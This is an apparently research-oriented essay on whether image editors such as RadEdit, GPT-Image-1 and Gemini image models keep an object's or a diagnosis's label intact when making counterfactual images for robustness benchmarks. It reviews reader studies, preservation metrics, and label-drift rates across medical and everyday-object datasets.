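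A model trained on X-rays should be better than CLIP at recognising a pneumothorax, but the score has the same weakness as in LANCE. If the text changes from "Pneumothorax" to "No acute cardiopulmonary process", removing the drain as well may raise the score, because normal X-rays rarely show drains. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that the score is not suited to detecting the artifacts of LANCE and DiffEdit, and that it relies on a model that may be biased. The generator also uses BioViL-T's text encoder, so an error in how a word is encoded could affect both the edit and its score. The published evaluation does not include a radiologist's review of the edited images.

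### What the masks guarantee

The keep mask preserves the exact values of the cells it covers, but the pixels there may still differ from the original, because each cell corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels and the autoencoder also uses neighbouring cells when it converts the grid back into a picture. The difference could matter for a thin tube.

RadEdit does not protect a finding outside both masks. The generator redraws that area without a prompt, so a small nodule there could fade or a new shadow could appear. Pérez-García and colleagues say they cannot completely rule out unwanted changes.

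A badly drawn mask can preserve the disease that the edit should remove. In the COVID-19 test, the keep mask included any sign of the disease outside the boxes, so the program restored it at every step and the image was still labelled negative. In the pneumothorax test, the annotators' outlines often left out the borders of the pneumothorax or the drain, so Pérez-García and colleagues widened both masks. But a drain often runs through the pneumothorax it treats, so a wider keep mask around the drain also preserves a strip of the pneumothorax.

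The conference version of *RadEdit* adds that editing just one structure may fail, because an X-ray projects a three-dimensional body onto a flat picture and structures can overlap. Some edits also change the correct mask. For example, an enlarged heart covers part of the lungs, so the old lung outline would no longer be right.

### Do expert readers still see the same diagnosis?

Later studies confirm that correlated findings are a common problem. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, Kumar, Pertzov and colleagues (2025) used LANCE's editing method with a generator retrained on chest X-rays. When they used it to remove cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), it also removed the pacemaker but left other devices in place. The training text mentioned only "support devices", so the generator had learned the link between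 cardiomegaly and pacemakers from the images.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with an editor that uses no masks. The researchers added each of eight findings separately to 100 X-rays without any documented disease. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 of the 800 edited images without knowing the prompts, and they judged 93% of the images realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images.

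However, the readers also saw cardiomegaly in 92% of the images with added edema and in 35% to 50% of those with each of the other findings. Copying the healthy original's labels and adding only the requested finding would mislabel every image in which they saw cardiomegaly. Heart failure often causes edema, so seeing edema and cardiomegaly together is at least medically plausible. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because Cooke and colleagues did not test how often the same readers report cardiomegaly in real, unedited X-rays.

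*Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, 2026) proposes measuring such changes automatically by tracking a classifier's scores for 14 other findings while an edit adds fluid around the lungs. This is useful for finding which diseases a generator links together. But the reported drift values are unreliable because some exceed 1, which is impossible for an average difference between probabilities.

Afaq and Raza (2026), who have a competing editor, also ran a reader study of RadEdit in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*. They gave two readers the results of 240 requests per method without saying which method had produced each result. An edit was valid if it made the requested change, changed no other finding and had no serious flaws.

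| Method | Requested change made | Other finding changed | Valid edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadEdit | 92.1% | 7.1% | 82.1% |
| Afaq and Raza's editor | 96.7% | 1.7% | 93.3% |

RadEdit's 7.1% is 17 images, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 11%. This is the best available estimate of how often RadEdit changes another finding, but Afaq and Raza ran RadEdit themselves and don't describe the masks they gave it or state the readers' qualifications. Their own editor copies the original pixels back outside its mask after decoding, which removes the problem with the compressed grid. They point out that copying the pixels back doesn't show that the mask covers the right region.

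A convincing image can still have the wrong label, so realism has to be judged separately from diagnosis. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 breast X-rays edited to look healthy and 30 real healthy ones without knowing which were which. Both kinds often received middling marks for realism, which shows why real images are needed as a control.

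A study of retinal photographs tested the diagnosis more directly. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), five ophthalmologists sorted 20 real and 20 edited images into healthy eyes and eyes with diabetic damage. Their answers matched the label for 81% of the real images and 78% of the edited ones. If readers are equally accurate on both kinds, and a drifted image simply shows the opposite diagnosis, a share f of drifted images gives

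78% = (1 − f) × 81% + f × 19%

so f is about 5%. With so few images the estimate is very uncertain, and the published interval would allow a drifted share of more than a quarter. The same design would suit RadEdit's pneumothorax test, where radiologists could read the edited images mixed with the 16 real X-rays that show a drain and no pneumothorax.

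## What newer image editors preserve

Most of the label losses described so far come from Stable Diffusion and related generators. Since 2025, benchmark builders have also been able to give a photograph and a plain instruction, such as "put the bench in a swimming pool", to OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, Google's Gemini image models or FLUX Kontext. These editors follow instructions much better than older ones, but they don't necessarily keep the labelled object more often, so LANCE's label consistency of 95% could be too low or too high an estimate for them.

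### An early comparison (EditVal)

*EDITVAL* (Basu, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) compared eight editing methods based on Stable Diffusion, including the one LANCE uses. It defined 648 edits of 13 types for 92 COCO photographs of 19 kinds of object. An edit could add, replace or move an object, add one at a stated position, or change an object's size, parts, texture, colour, shape, action or viewpoint. It could also change the picture's background or style.

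Mechanical Turk workers compared each edited picture with the original and gave three scores from 0 to 3, for how well the method had made the edit, kept the other properties of the main object, and kept the rest of the picture. A 0 on the second score meant that the object had changed completely. The share of pictures with that score would come close to a drift rate, but Basu and colleagues report average scores.

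Moving an object was the hardest edit. Most methods succeeded in 0% to 15% of cases, according to an automatic check with an object detector. The range was 0% to 30% for adding an object at a stated position and 35% to 55% for adding one anywhere.

Some methods made the requested change but also altered the labelled object. When DreamBooth replaced the background behind a car, it also changed the car's size and viewpoint. SINE, which adapts the generator to a single photograph, replaced only part of the background and changed the car significantly. When the requested edit was to turn a boat black, DreamBooth changed the background instead of the boat's colour. InstructPix2Pix and LANCE's method best preserved both the object and its surroundings.

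Basu and colleagues also used DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, to measure how similar the edited pictures were to the originals. Similarity stayed high for attempts to move an object, presumably because the methods had changed the pictures so little. An editor that returned every photograph untouched would get a perfect score on this measure. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* points out the same problem, and most later evaluations score the requested change and the preserved content separately.

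### Scoring the object and the background separately (HATIE)

HATIE, a benchmark that Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards Scalable Human-aligned Benchmark for Text-guided Image Editing*, is far larger. It has 18,226 photographs and 49,840 editing requests, and no person has to look at the results. An object detector outlines the object in the original and in the edited picture, and the program crops both and scales them to the same size. It then computes

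object consistency = w₁ × perceptual similarity + w₂ × DINO similarity + w₃ × pixel similarity + w₄ × position score + w₅ × size score

where the weights add up to 1. Perceptual similarity comes from LPIPS, a measure that compares the features a neural network finds in two pictures. The last two scores fall if the object has moved or changed size. For the background, the program uses only the first three. Separate "fidelity" scores measure whether the requested change took place.

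To choose the weights, Ryu and colleagues showed pairs of edits by six editors to 24 people, with three people answering each question. They then searched for the weights under which the editors' win rates best matched people's choices. On edits they had set aside for testing, the rank correlation with people was 0.93 for object consistency, 0.89 for background consistency and 0.71 for the total score.

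These correlations are less precise than they look, because they are based on rankings of only six editors. The published figures imply that the background score put two of the 15 possible pairs of editors in the wrong order. The test used new edits but the same six editors, so it can't show whether the weights work for a different kind of editor. It also measures agreement about which editor is better on average, not about whether an object was preserved in a particular picture.

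HATIE's results also show a trade-off between consistency and fidelity. Of the nine editors tested, Imagic had the highest object consistency (0.92) and the lowest object fidelity (0.23), so it probably preserved objects partly by editing them little. When Ryu and colleagues weakened prompt-to-prompt's edits, consistency rose and fidelity fell. All nine editors are older diffusion methods.

HATIE's classes are also too broad for measuring label drift. Its objects belong to 76 COCO classes, such as "dog", so if an edit turned a spaniel into a terrier, the detector would still find a dog. The similarity scores might fall a little, but they would also fall if the spaniel turned its head.

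### Following the instruction and leaving the rest alone (GIE-Bench)

Qian, Lu and colleagues (2025) included GPT-Image-1 among the editors they tested in *GIE-Bench*. They started with 2,000 stock photographs, had GPT-4o write three editing instructions for each, and reviewed all 6,000 pairs of photograph and instruction by hand. After removing those with unclear instructions or inaccurate masks, they had 1,080 pairs left, 120 for each of nine types of edit.

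A multiple-choice question tests whether the editor made the requested change. If the instruction is to make a black mug red, GPT-4o looks at the edited picture and answers what colour the mug is. When shown the unedited photographs, GPT-4o chose the answer expected after the edit only 17% of the time, so most questions depend on the edit.

They mask the target of the edit and compare the rest of the picture with the original. They first align the two pictures, because an editor may shift the whole scene slightly. The table gives two of their measures. SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark, while CLIP similarity compares the content more loosely. Both are 1 for identical pictures.

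| Editor | Edits correct, all types | Background edits correct | SSIM outside the mask | CLIP similarity outside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.0% | 98.2% | 0.570 | 0.949 |
| OmniGen | 60.7% | 85.8% | 0.457 | 0.894 |
| MagicBrush | 48.3% | 82.5% | 0.870 | 0.949 |
| MGIE | 36.6% | 58.3% | 0.756 | 0.919 |
| InstructDiffusion | 35.2% | 60.8% | 0.724 | 0.910 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 32.3% | 43.3% | 0.754 | 0.936 |
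| InstructPix2Pix, CLIP version | 30.7% | 51.7% | 0.756 | 0.938 |
| OneDiffusion | 29.8% | 35.0% | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| HQ-Edit | 7.7% | 14.2% | 0.478 | 0.895 |
| Stable Diffusion | 5.3% | 3.3% | 0.669 | 0.879 |

GPT-Image-1 made the requested change far more often than any other editor. It still scored 82.4% when the judge was Gemini 2 Flash instead of GPT-4o, which comes from the same company as GPT-Image-1 and also wrote the questions. It was weaker at changing size (45%) and layout (63%). It scored 98% on background changes, so a robustness benchmark that uses it for these edits should have far fewer pictures without the intended shift than one that uses InstructPix2Pix.

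Preservation is harder to judge. Qian and colleagues conclude that GPT-Image-1 often changes regions unrelated to the instruction, for example by altering textures or lighting. Its SSIM is the third lowest of the ten, but its CLIP similarity is the third highest, probably because it redraws the whole picture, keeping the same things in it but few of the same pixels. Small shifts that the alignment missed would have a similar effect.

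People's ratings of preservation agreed well with both measures (rank correlations of 0.88 for SSIM and 0.95 for CLIP). But GPT-Image-1 was not yet available through OpenAI's API, so the raters saw only images from the other nine editors. It is therefore unknown which measure better matches human judgement for an editor that redraws everything.

The masks make the preservation scores hard to use for checking labels. When the instruction is to change a mug's colour or texture, the mask hides the mug, so the score covers everything except the labelled object. In a background edit, the area outside the mask should be the object, which is the part we need to check. But the published preservation scores are averages over all nine types of edit.

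### Why preservation is not label consistency

An object can keep its class even when an edit changes most of its appearance. If an editor moves a golden retriever from a lawn to a beach and redraws it as another golden retriever facing the other way, nearly every pixel of the dog changes. A preservation score would be low, but the label would still be correct. A scoring guide in *Text-Vision Co-Instructed Image Editing* (2026) gives such a result 2 points out of 4 because the object looks like a different member of the same category.

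A tiny change can also remove the feature that distinguishes a fine-grained class. In the breeding season, the common tern has a red bill with a black tip, while the very similar Arctic tern's bill is all red. If the editor leaves out the black tip, a birdwatcher may well name the wrong species. In a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, a 20 by 20 pixel tip covers 0.04% of the area, so losing it would hardly affect a similarity score.

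A successful edit of texture or material also lowers an object's similarity to the original, since a ladle that becomes leather should look different. *Alterbute*, which presents an editor for such attributes, raises this problem and adds that a method can match the prompt very well by replacing the original object with a new one.

Preserving an individual is a stricter requirement than preserving a class. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) tested older editors on retinal photographs and found that even minor edits could remove features that identify the patient. When readers compared the originals with edits by one method, SDEdit, they thought the two showed different eyes more often than they thought the eye was the same. A diagnosis could still be correct for such an edited picture, but the picture could no longer be fairly compared with the original.

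HATIE's and GIE-Bench's scores therefore cannot be converted into a label-consistency rate. Measuring that rate requires asking people whether the label still applies.

### When people stop using a name (the Dax study)

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested how people and vision-language models extend a new word to altered versions of an object. Gemini 3 Pro Image generated pictures of 90 objects on white backgrounds. Thirty were familiar, such as a ladle or a golden retriever; 30 combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster; and 30 resembled nothing in the real world. Each object had an invented name, such as "blomwich" for a chair.

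They then altered each object in 11 ways, in up to 20 steps, producing 19,176 pictures. Five of the changes, such as noise, were simple enough for a program to apply without a generator. For the other six, they used Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. To remove parts or deform the shape, they applied the same instruction repeatedly, each time to the result of the previous step.

Thirty people rated 800 pairs of pictures, each an original beside an altered version, with three ratings per pair. They said on a scale from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that both pictures could have the invented name. Five models answered the same question. The table shows how people's ratings fell and their rank correlation with two of the models' ratings over eight steps.

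| Change | People's ratings | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing parts | among the steepest falls, below 3 by step 10 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Adding parts | among the steepest falls | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Deforming the shape | next steepest, below 3 by step 10 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Rougher drawing style | next steepest | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| New texture | smaller fall | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| New colour | smaller fall | 0.97 | 0.76 |
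| New background | smaller fall | 0.25 | −0.25 |

A rating of 3 means "somewhat disagree", so by the tenth step people on average no longer accepted the name for objects that had lost parts or been deformed. The average rating must have passed the neutral 4 at an earlier step. The correlations for backgrounds are probably low because the ratings hardly changed from step to step.

The boundary also depends on the object. By the last step, people rated the unfamiliar objects about two points lower than the familiar ones. Robustness benchmarks use familiar classes, so their labels probably stay correct for longer than these averages suggest. But an edit must preserve more than a dog's general shape for its breed label to stay correct.

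Ratings fell only mildly for changes to texture and background, the changes that robustness benchmarks use most. For backgrounds, Tür and colleagues generated an empty scene and pasted the original object onto it. For textures, they blended the original with one textured version in growing proportions. The background ratings therefore show that people keep using an object's name in a strange setting, but they don't show whether a Gemini model preserves the object when it edits the setting.

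**Models were more lenient than people.** At step 10, people's average score for missing parts and deformed shapes was below 3, while most models' averages were still between 4 and 6. A filter that relied on such a model would keep many pictures whose label people would reject. In another test, Qwen2-VL 7B gave a 6 in 30% of comparisons between completely different objects. None of the five models was a leading one in 2026, so stronger models may be stricter.

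Tür and colleagues also checked 100 pairs of neighbouring steps by hand and found 18 faulty (95% interval about 12% to 27%). In these, the editor either had not made the change properly or had also altered something else, for instance by removing one part and adding another. A Gemini model had already checked each step and requested up to ten new attempts. If faults occurred independently at that rate, only about 14% of ten-step sequences would be free of them. For a benchmark that needs several strengths of one edit, it would be better to start from the original photograph each time.

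### Graded labels near the boundary

People's ratings fell over several steps, much as label loss in CNS-Bench grew with the severity of the shift. People would disagree about whether some of the pictures in between still show a ladle. With a yes-or-no label, each of these pictures has to count as either valid or drifted, and that choice can noticeably change a classifier's score.

Suppose five raters judge whether 300 edited images of ladles still show a ladle. All five accept 200 of the images, three of the five accept another 60, and none accept the last 40. A classifier labels 170 images in the first group and 30 in the second as "ladle".

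| Pictures counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Those that most raters accept | 200 / 260 = 76.9% |
| Those that all raters accept | 170 / 200 = 85.0% |
| All, weighted by the share of raters who accept them | (170 + 0.6 × 30) / (200 + 0.6 × 60) = 79.7% |

Every row uses the same classifier, but its accuracy is 8 points higher under the strictest rule than under the majority rule. The weighted figure avoids a sharp cutoff, but the best solution is to publish the ratings with the pictures. Anyone could then see whether a classifier fails on clear ladles or only on those that people also disagree about. With three ratings per picture, as in the Dax study, the share of raters who agree with the label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so doubtful pictures need more raters than clear ones.

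### Rejection rates for editors from 2025 and 2026

Most published figures for the newer editors measure whether an edit succeeded. *Pico-Banana-400K* (2025) describes a large set of edits made with Google's Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image). The success rate was 93% for strong artistic styles, 83% for removing an object or replacing it with one of another category, and 58% for changing a font. Typical failures included accidental changes near the target and slight drift in colour or texture. These could be confounding shifts or, for an animal with fine markings, label drift, but the success rates do not distinguish between the two.

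Some projects report how many edits they rejected, and the rates can be high. In *DreamRealm*, GPT-Image-2 made 968 pictures from 990 requests to change an object's size. An automatic check passed 673 of them, but 44% of those did not get human approval, which left 380. Size was also GPT-Image-1's worst type of edit in GIE-Bench, which suggests other types would do better.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a similar rate for counting instructions, such as giving an animal an exact number of legs. Only 110 of the 302 counting pictures (36%) were acceptable. For CompoSET, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made the edits, and the reviewer removed 22% of them.

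These edits are meant to make the old answer wrong, so the old answer is probably still right for many of the rejected pictures. A robustness benchmark instead needs edits that keep the old label correct. An editor that tends to draw a normal four-legged dog whatever the instruction will do badly in the counting test, but the same tendency may keep the label "dog" correct when only the background should change.

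**Automatic checks.** *SafetyPairs* (2025) checks each FLUX Kontext edit with about five yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. Including a question such as "Is there a ladle?" would make this a simple label check. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires edits by FLUX.2 and Gemini to change enough inside a mask and little outside it. This is good for finding accidental changes, but as a preservation check it has the same limits as the scores in GIE-Bench.

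The choice of judge also matters. In *GEditBench v2* (2026), which tests automatic judges of edits, Gemini 3 Pro scored 87 out of 100 on both background and material changes. EditReward, a model built for judging edits, scored 53 on background changes and 57 on material changes.

**Null edits.** Newer editors can also alter a picture when nobody asks for a change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a null edit with Qwen-Image-Edit. Its examples show differences at a blue curtain, a window, and a road and its kerb. *Banana100* (2026) has Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) copy 13 pictures over and over. Asking people to name the object after each copy would show how long it stays recognizable as its class. However, the same model generated 11 of the 13 starting pictures, which may make them easier to copy than photographs.

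*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* also uses Gemini to redraw ordinary pictures without changing the correct answer. These pictures provide a baseline from the same generator, like the base set of ImageNet*.

No published robustness benchmark appears to use these editors, keep the original class labels and report a human rejection rate. There also seems to be no figure for how often people still accept the original class after one of these editors changes a background, texture or pose.

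ImageNet-OOC1k, a benchmark of objects in unusual settings from *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), avoids the problem by not using such an editor. Its images combine objects of 918 ImageNet classes, cut out of photographs, with 1,137 backgrounds. An older kind of inpainting model, under human supervision, fills the holes left by objects removed from those backgrounds. The labelled object stays photographic, though a crop can still look out of place or be too small to recognise.

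Some researchers use the new editors to test classifiers. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) used Nano Banana to remove written labels and side markers from 200 chest X-rays and compared classifiers' answers before and after. The edits were supposed to leave the anatomy unchanged but, as with RadEdit, radiologists would have to read the edited X-rays to confirm that they did.

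A first estimate for everyday objects would take much less work. A team could edit 300 photographs with one of these editors, mix in the unedited originals and null edits, and ask several people to name each object and say how sure they are. If nine of the 300 edits no longer showed the original class of object, the 95% interval for the rate of label loss would be about 1.6% to 5.6%, much narrower than the one for LANCE's 50 pictures.
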